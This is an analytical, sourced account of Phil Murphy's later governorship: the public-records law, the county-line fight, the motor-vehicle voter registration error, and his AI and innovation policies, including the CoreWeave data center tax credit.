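In June 2024 Murphy signed a law that weakened the Open Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. Previously, someone who sued over a refused request and won could recover legal fees from the agency. Under the new law, recovering fees usually requires showing that the agency acted in bad faith or unreasonably, so fewer people can afford to sue. Open-government groups strongly opposed the law.

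Murphy said changing the law "was not a passion of mine", but legislators wanted it and he needed their votes for other things. He did not regret signing the bill and pointed out that his own office had no backlog of requests. The lack of a backlog answers a complaint about slow replies, but critics mainly objected to what happens when an agency refuses a request.

The fight over the county line, the ballot layout that had helped Murphy in 2017, began with his wife's campaign for the US Senate. Tammy Murphy entered the race in November 2023, after prosecutors charged Senator Bob Menendez with bribery. She had never held elected office, but the party chairs in several of the largest counties quickly backed her. Many Democrats saw this as a favor to the governor, whose signature the chairs and their allies needed on budgets and appointments.

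Tammy Murphy's main rival, Representative Andy Kim, sued in February 2024 to stop counties from using the ballot layout known as the line. Attorney General Matt Platkin, a Phil Murphy appointee, told the judge in March that he would not defend it. The governor's office replied that attorneys general must defend state laws. Tammy Murphy withdrew on March 24, and five days later the judge barred the line from that June's Democratic primary. Kim won the Senate seat. In March 2025, Phil Murphy signed a law that replaced the line with a layout grouping candidates by office.

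Murphy insists that his wife could have won by spending more, but did not want to split the party. He also says that being married to an elected official makes running harder for a woman. That may be partly true, but her marriage to the governor was also the most likely reason the chairs backed a first-time candidate over a sitting congressman.

Murphy more broadly defends working with party leaders as a way to get results. He told New Jersey Globe that a governor can use the system to pass an agenda or "sit on the outside, throw stones at it" and get nothing done. He calls himself a "proud progressive and a cold-blooded capitalist" and his administration the most progressive in the state's history, so he rejects the idea "that we need to burn the house down". He even praised senatorial courtesy, the unwritten rule that lets senators block nominees from their home counties, although it had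 kept his choice for state comptroller in an acting role for six years.

The wage, tax and marijuana laws support his claim that the system could deliver progressive policies, but they don't address the objection that the line gave a few party officials too much say over whom voters could realistically choose.

### After office and the voter registration error

Three hours before Sherrill's inauguration on January 20, 2026, Murphy let two bills to protect immigrants die by leaving them unsigned. New Jersey Globe (2026) reported that advocates who had pushed for the bills were angry. He and his wife planned to leave that night for several weeks in Europe and then travel to warmer places. He had no next job to announce and said he would not run for governor again, although the constitution would allow it after a gap.

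Six months later, on July 21, Sherrill announced that the Motor Vehicle Commission (MVC), which issues driver's licenses, had registered about 6,600 people to vote after they said they were not US citizens. Under a law Murphy signed in 2018, the agency automatically registers eligible people when they apply for a license or state ID. Applicants answer a citizenship question on a keypad. Between June 12, 2023 and June 25, 2024, the system forwarded people's details for registration even when they had pressed "No", according to New Jersey Globe's *MVC tells noncitizens they were placed on voter rolls*.

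The agency corrected the fault in June 2024, but nobody told the public or removed the people it had already registered. Sherrill said she learned of the problem on July 15, 2026. She called it unacceptable that no one in the previous administration had disclosed it or acted on it.

Three days after her announcement, Murphy said through a spokesman that he "had no knowledge of any software glitch" of this kind before that Tuesday and that he welcomed the review. Hayes (2026), in *Former NJ governor claims 'no knowledge' of glitch that let noncitizens vote*, also quotes two Republican state senators. Kristin Corrado said that everyone claiming not to have known only raised more troubling questions. Declan O'Scanlon said he had not seen anyone accuse Murphy of direct knowledge, but he blamed the administration for setting up a system that "numerous people called out as deeply flawed".

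Some evidence supports O'Scanlon's version. According to *They saw it coming* (Scott, 2026), a lawmaker asked the head of the MVC at a 2019 hearing whether anyone checked that the people it registered were eligible, and the answer was no. This shows that Murphy's administration had a warning about the missing check four years before the error, but not that he knew about the error itself.

Who caused it is also in dispute. Sherrill blamed the software company, IDEMIA, and replaced it. The company denies fault and says the MVC failed to exclude noncitizens, according to NewsRadio WHAM 1180's *French Software Company Pushes Back Amidst NJ Voter Flap* (2026). Sherrill hired a law firm headed by Jeffrey Chiesa, a former Republican attorney general, to investigate. One of the firm's founding partners worked on Murphy's transition in 2017, and three of its lawyers worked on Sherrill's. Republicans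 want a separate inquiry with subpoena powers.

In August the state removed about 5,100 people from the rolls and sent another 1,450 cases to county officials for review. It estimated that about 340 noncitizens had voted, slightly fewer than it first thought (Hayes, 2026, *Over 5K removed from NJ voter rolls after noncitizen registration, governor says*). In October investigators reported about 1,100 more faulty registrations, none involving noncitizens. Most were for people who had answered "no" when asked whether they were old enough, and most of the rest were for people serving criminal sentences (Hayes, 2026, *NJ probe finds about 1,100 more problematic voter registrations*). The investigation was ongoing, and the firm's findings on the original error were not public.

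The state then released voting records. In *FRIDAY DUMP*, a December 4 post on a conservative blog, Rooney (2026) counted 1,005 votes in 41 elections by people who had answered "no" on citizenship. Some of these people may have voted more than once, so the total alone does not contradict the figure of 340. But 366 of the votes were in the November 2024 general election, when each person could vote only once, so at least 366 people voted. Some of them may have been citizens who had pressed the wrong button or been naturalized since answering. Rooney acknowledges that the records do not settle anyone's citizenship.

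The 1,005 votes are few compared with the more than 4 million that New Jersey cast in the 2024 presidential election. In July the state said it had no evidence that they had changed a result, though an effect on a close local race is harder to rule out. The timing matters more for judging Murphy's administration, because at least 815 of the votes came after the MVC had corrected the software, and most of those came while he was still governor. Checking the existing registrations in June 2024 would have prevented them. The investigators have not yet said publicly who knew about the error then or, if nobody did, why not.

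## Technology, innovation and AI policy as governor

Murphy's AI policy grew out of an economic plan he announced on October 1, 2018, in his first year as governor. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority (EDA), the state agency that awards business tax credits and grants and makes investments, handled much of the work.

### The 2018 economic plan

The plan, the EDA's *The State of Innovation*, says New Jersey had lost its lead. The state was the birthplace of the transistor and still had more scientists and engineers per square mile than anywhere else in the country. But it added only about 50,000 jobs between 2007 and 2017, while the average state added nearly 175,000. Its median wage, adjusted for inflation, fell faster than in all but one other state. Murphy blamed underinvestment in education, training and cities.

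Some of the evidence is weaker than the plan implies. According to the plan's text, New Jersey keeps only 38% of its college graduates, while peer states keep "nearly 50% or more". But in the plan's chart, only two of the eight Northeastern peers, New York and Pennsylvania, come near that level, and Connecticut, Virginia, Delaware and Rhode Island do no better than New Jersey.

The New Jersey Governor's Office's *Governor Phil Murphy Unveils Economic Development Strategic Plan* (2018) lists five goals for 2025:

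- Faster job growth than the peer states, with about 300,000 more jobs.
- Faster median wage growth than the peer states, with a rise of about 4%, or $1,500.
- Double the venture capital, with $625 million in new investment, and about 40,000 more women and minorities in science and technology.
- Smaller racial and gender gaps, with about 42,000 more women and minorities in work and wages $15,000 to $23,000 higher for those groups.
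- Poverty rates in the cities no higher than the statewide average of 2018.

New Jersey missed the jobs target, adding roughly 200,000 jobs between Murphy's announcement of the plan and 2025, according to federal payroll data. The pandemic partly excuses the shortfall, since it eliminated hundreds of thousands of jobs in the spring of 2020. The state also missed the poverty goal. About 10% of New Jerseyans were poor in 2018, and the rate is still above 20% in Newark, Camden and Trenton, according to recent Census Bureau estimates.

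The wage target is meaningful only if it is adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 30% over the period, so a $1,500 raise before inflation would have left the typical worker much poorer. Venture capital investment is a poor test of whether Murphy's policies succeeded or failed, because it surged nationwide in 2021 and then fell back.

In his farewell address of January 13, 2026 (InsiderNJ, *LIVE STREAM*), Murphy said New Jersey had built the fastest-growing economy in the Northeast. But he did not return to the five goals, none of which was about total output.

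### The Innovation Evergreen Fund

The plan's most original proposal was the Innovation Evergreen Fund, which would invest in New Jersey start-ups alongside venture capital firms. According to WHYY's *Murphy unveils plan to attract business to New Jersey* (2018), the EDA would auction about $60 million in tax credits to companies that owed state tax. A company might pay 85 cents for a credit worth a dollar, so it would save money and the state would get cash immediately in exchange for lower tax revenue later. The venture capital firms would match the state's money.

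The administration expected this to produce about $500 million over five years. That is plausible if the auctions were annual, because $300 million in credits, sold at a discount and matched dollar for dollar, comes to about that much. But only half would be private money, and some of that might have gone to New Jersey companies anyway.

Murphy acknowledged that the state could lose money. He expected some investments to do very well, others to bring modest gains, and perhaps "a foul ball or two", with the returns going into more start-ups. In *New Jersey Leaders Continue to Applaud Governor Murphy's Economic Development Strategic Plan* (2018), a collection of endorsements published by the governor's office, Aaron Price, who ran a start-up network, praised the plan to have professional investors choose the companies.

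The fund needed a law, and Murphy did not get one until January 2021, after a long dispute with the legislature over business tax credits. That left less than five years before the plan's deadline.

### The Office of Innovation

In 2018, Murphy set up an Office of Innovation to improve how residents deal with the state. Beth Noveck, a professor who had led the Obama White House's work on open government, headed it as chief innovation officer. By mid-2024, Dave Cole held that post and Noveck was the state's chief AI strategist.

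Most of the office's work was on ordinary services such as websites, forms and call centers. According to the office's own impact report, cited in *Murphy signs law creating New Jersey Innovation Authority* (Fazelpoor, 2026), the office cut the time needed to apply for unemployment insurance by more than three hours and helped over 65,000 entrepreneurs start businesses faster. The report also estimates an economic impact of $167 million in 2024, which is harder to check because many of those businesses would have opened without the website.

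On January 5, 2026, two weeks before leaving office, Murphy signed a law that turned the office into the New Jersey Innovation Authority, with a 13-member board. A governor can close an office that exists only by executive decision, but abolishing the authority would take another law.

### The AI Task Force

Murphy took his first major step on AI on October 10, 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he signed *Executive Order No. 346*. The order created the AI Task Force to study AI's effects on society and recommend ways for government to encourage its ethical use. Its three co-chairs were Christopher Rein, the state's chief technology officer; Noveck; and Tim Sullivan, the EDA's chief executive. The task force had 12 months to report and was "purely advisory".

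Sullivan's agency had the job of attracting AI companies, so one of the leaders of the study of AI's effects also had a stake in the industry's growth. The attorney general and the labor commissioner were members but not co-chairs.

The order also gave state agencies work to do in the meantime. In November 2023 the Office of Information Technology issued a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. According to *Governor Murphy Announces New Policy to Promote State Employees' Responsible Use* (2023), state employees had to disclose when they used generative AI tools, check the output independently and keep confidential data out of the tools. The first training was a short video. In July 2024 the state introduced a free, voluntary full course and the NJ AI Assistant, a chatbot hosted on state infrastructure.

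State workers needed the training. In a state survey in May and June 2024, a large majority of the more than 5,000 workers who responded were unfamiliar with generative AI, according to the NJ AI Task Force's *Your Future of AI* (2024).

Murphy received the final report on November 12, 2024, about a month after the deadline. The NJ AI Task Force had split into four working groups, and their main recommendations were these:

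- **Government use:** people should review what AI produces and make or check critical decisions. Agencies should begin with small pilots and test for bias.
- **Workers:** the state should teach AI skills in schools and colleges and expand its support for people changing jobs.
- **Equity:** poorer communities should get equal access to AI tools, and the state's civil rights division should explain how discrimination law applies to AI.
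- **Industry:** the state should attract AI and data center companies with tax credits and "optimized regulations".

The report is much more specific about risks than Murphy's speeches. It covers false answers, leaks of personal data, biased decisions about benefits, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and employees using unapproved tools. It is more cautious about regulation. The task force described a Colorado law that makes companies guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing, and the industry's objections to that law, but did not recommend a similar one for New Jersey. It left some questions to the federal government and considered others too new to answer.

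The task force also recommended that it keep meeting regularly, but Government Technology reported that the group had concluded its work and could be re-formed if needed.

### The argument for an AI Moonshot

Murphy announced the AI Moonshot in his State of the State address on January 9, 2024, ten months before the task force reported. The goal was for New Jersey's "top minds" to produce, within a decade, a series of AI-powered breakthroughs that would improve billions of lives (*Governor Murphy Delivers 2024 State of the State Address*). He mentioned new drugs and personalized teaching as examples. Unlike the 2018 plan, the Moonshot had no numerical targets, so it will be hard to say in 2034 whether it succeeded.

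In 2024 Murphy compared generative AI to the internet. He said people might have yawned if a governor had praised the internet's potential in 1994, and that generative AI was as big or "likely, a lot bigger". AI's progress since his remarks supports his view of the scale of the change. But the comparison is less encouraging for New Jersey, because the largest internet companies grew up elsewhere even though the state already had Bell Labs, Princeton and a great many engineers in 1994. By 2018 Murphy himself was saying the state had fallen behind. In 2024 he listed much the same advantages and did not explain why they would be enough this time.

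Murphy next argued that if New Jersey did not lead on AI, someone else would, and that China was "already working feverishly" to do so. Competition with China is a reason for the United States to invest in AI, but it gives New Jersey little reason to spend its own money. The state mostly competes for AI companies with other states, such as California and New York, and a company that chose one of them would still be American.

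Murphy described a future he wanted, in which health workers would have more opportunities and AI would create jobs instead of "killing them" and support teachers without replacing them. He offered no forecast or evidence that this would happen. A state can protect some of these jobs directly because it funds schools and employs many people, but it has much less influence over private employers.

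Murphy took public distrust of AI seriously. He said people had often heard that a new platform would change their lives, only for it to make things worse, and that it was reasonable to ask why AI would be different. He answered that the future of AI "has yet to be written" and that New Jersey could be its author. This greatly overstates what a state can do. New Jersey can set rules for its own agencies, punish harmful uses and decide whom to subsidize, but the companies building the most capable models are based elsewhere.

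The AI risks Murphy named in 2024 were lost jobs, AI becoming another disappointing technology, and falling behind China. He did not mention bias, privacy, cyberattacks, deepfakes or the electricity that AI would need. It is surprising that he left out deepfakes, because a few months earlier students at Westfield High School in New Jersey had used AI to make fake nude images of girls at the school.

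The speech got a mixed reception. DiMaio, the Assembly Republican leader, called parts of it "pie-in-the-sky" in WHYY's *N.J. Gov. Murphy focuses on affordability and AI* and complained that the state could not even get unemployment checks out.

By 2026 Murphy sounded less certain. In his farewell address, he told lawmakers that people were right to worry about jobs and about telling fact from fiction, and that he did not think anyone yet understood "the depth of change in store". In April 2025 he had signed a law creating civil and criminal penalties for harmful deepfakes, which he called a starting point. He did not say what should come next for AI, but he suggested following Australia in banning social media for children under 16.

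He still saw only two options for the state, to "step aside, watch, and wait" or to shape AI on its own terms, though earlier in the same speech he had criticized politicians for reducing decisions to a binary choice. A third option was to regulate AI and use it in government without subsidizing the industry. Neither address mentioned that advanced AI systems could escape human control.

### The Princeton hub

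On December 18, 2023, three weeks before the Moonshot speech, Murphy and Princeton University announced plans for an AI hub. The hub would bring together researchers, companies and start-ups, give them shared space and train workers, according to *Governor Murphy and Princeton University Announce Plans to Establish Artificial Intelligence Hub* (2023). Microsoft and CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out computing power for AI, joined as partners. When the hub opened in March 2025, the partners expected to invest more than $72 million over time, with up to $25 million from the EDA.

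In December 2025, the EDA (2025) announced a $20 million fund for start-ups connected with the hub, whose investors include CoreWeave. On January 16, 2026, four days before he left office, Murphy signed a memorandum of understanding with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several of the state's universities. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) reports that the state would put $25 million toward an AI supercomputer for students and researchers.

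It is too early to judge the hub by its discoveries. Murphy acknowledged this about his 12 innovation centers as a group, saying that the seeds "may not bloom today, or tomorrow".

### The AI tax credits

The largest sum went to the Next New Jersey Program, which Murphy signed into law in July 2024. It offered up to $500 million in tax credits to AI businesses and large AI data centers. To qualify, a company had to invest at least $100 million, create at least 100 full-time jobs paying at least 120% of the county's median salary, and work with a New Jersey research university, start-up or similar partner.

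The EDA's *Next New Jersey Program* gives the formula. The award was the smallest of three amounts:

1. 0.1% of the investment, multiplied by the number of new jobs
2. 25% of the investment
3. $250 million

Because the first amount multiplies investment by jobs, expensive projects with few workers get a very large sum per job. A company that invested $100 million and created 100 jobs would get $10 million, or $100,000 per job. CoreWeave proposed a data center in Kenilworth costing about $1.8 billion, with 143 jobs. The first amount came to $257 million, so the $250 million cap applied, or about $1.75 million per job.

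The EDA approved the award in November 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break to Data Center*. CoreWeave gets $50 million a year for five years and must keep the jobs in New Jersey for ten. The state can reduce or revoke the credits if the company doesn't.

Peter Chen of New Jersey Policy Perspective, a think tank, asked why the state needed to subsidize an industry that was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars. The timing supports him, since construction in Kenilworth began in September 2025, two months before the EDA approved the credit. CoreWeave may have been counting on the money, because the law was more than a year old by then, but it started without a guarantee. Chen also objected that the AI program did not require large projects to sign an agreement on benefits for the local community, although the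 two older programs whose unused funds paid for the AI credits did.

Murphy had criticized subsidies on similar grounds. In 2018 he called the state's existing tax credits unfocused and inefficient, and wanted to cap them and put job creation first. The AI program had a cap, but half of the original total went to a project with 143 permanent jobs. The cost per job leaves out construction work and any local property taxes, so it somewhat exaggerates how bad the deal was.

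CoreWeave was also involved with the policy from the start. Its co-founder Brian Venturo was a guest at the Moonshot speech, took part in the task force's work and praised the tax credit law in *Governor Murphy Signs Legislation to Spur Investment in New Jersey's AI Sector* (2024). The award followed a published formula, and these ties are not evidence of favoritism in it. The task force also consulted unions, academics and the American Civil Liberties Union, but the state was still taking advice on AI policy from a company that stood to gain a great deal from it.

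Murphy's general defense was that innovation would pay for itself. He told New Jersey Globe that the innovation centers would produce "the next Microsoft, Apple, J&J, Merck", and that tax revenue would follow. That could happen with a research hub full of start-ups, but the argument is weaker for a data center, which employs few people and mostly runs software for customers who can be anywhere.

### Measured gains in state services

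Murphy's best evidence that AI was already useful came from inside government. By November 2024, more than 9,000 employees had started or finished the training, and *Murphy Administration Releases Report from Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024) reported that over 7,000 had used the NJ AI Assistant.

The claims about results are less consistent:

- **Emails:** the labor department used AI to rewrite messages in plain language. *Governor Murphy Unveils AI Tool For State Employees and Training Course* (2024) reports that residents then replied 35% faster. The task force reported a 35% higher response rate, which is a different result.
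- **Phone calls:** the tax division used AI to analyze calls about ANCHOR, a property tax relief program, and improve the phone menu. The number of successfully resolved calls rose by 50%. In 2026 Murphy credited this to the NJ AI Assistant, but the state had announced the figure on the day it launched the assistant.
- **Food aid:** Murphy said AI had helped to find and feed 100,000 children who might otherwise have gone hungry. Fazelpoor attributes the same number to "data-driven outreach" and does not mention AI.

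None of these accounts includes a comparison group. The rise in resolved calls, for example, could partly reflect a rise in calls. The improvements may well be real, but it is unclear how much generative AI contributed to them.

### Data centers and electricity prices

Electric bills in New Jersey rose about 20% in June 2025. WHYY attributed the increase to demand growing faster than supply, and data centers were a major reason for that growth. CoreWeave says its Kenilworth data center could need up to 250 megawatts, roughly the average use of 211,000 American homes. The site was not due to open until early 2027, so it did not directly cause the 2025 increase, but it will add to demand.

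In his exit interview, Murphy also blamed the Trump administration and the regional grid operator, PJM. He said the administration had foolishly suspended offshore wind, taking 11.5 gigawatts of planned supply "off the table", and that PJM had "not done what it needs to do". He pointed to his own work on nuclear power, solar, storage and relief payments, and did not mention data centers in his answer.

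The first part of this explanation does not fit the timing. Through auctions, PJM pays power plants to be available in a later year, and customers cover the cost. The auction that pushed up bills in June 2025 took place in July 2024, six months before Trump returned to office. The loss of offshore wind could still keep prices high in later years. Murphy had a better case against PJM, because delays in connecting new power plants did contribute to the shortage.

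The legislature passed a bill to create special electricity rates for large data centers, which could have shifted more of the cost onto them. Murphy did not sign it, so it did not become law. State senator Raj Mukherji, a main sponsor of the tax credits, thought New Jersey could welcome AI companies and still make them pay for the grid upgrades they required. Murphy's decision left the state with the tax credits but without the special rates that could have protected other customers. Lawmakers reintroduced the bill in January 2026.

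### Changes under Mikie Sherrill

Governor Sherrill kept the Innovation Authority and announced on January 5, 2026, that Dave Cole would continue as chief innovation officer. She was more skeptical of the tax credits. She had campaigned on freezing utility rates, and when asked about CoreWeave, her office said she welcomed data centers but did not want residents to pay for the centers' energy demand.

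After months of public anger over data centers, Governor Mikie Sherrill's office paused the AI tax credit program in June 2026 to review it (Keating, 2026). On August 27 she signed a law that cut the program's total from $500 million to $250 million. The EDA says the smaller amount is fully allocated and the program no longer accepts applications. Since CoreWeave was awarded $250 million, it appears to be the only company that will benefit.

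In November Sherrill ordered a new economic strategy of her own, "New Jersey Means Business", to attract investment and support existing employers.
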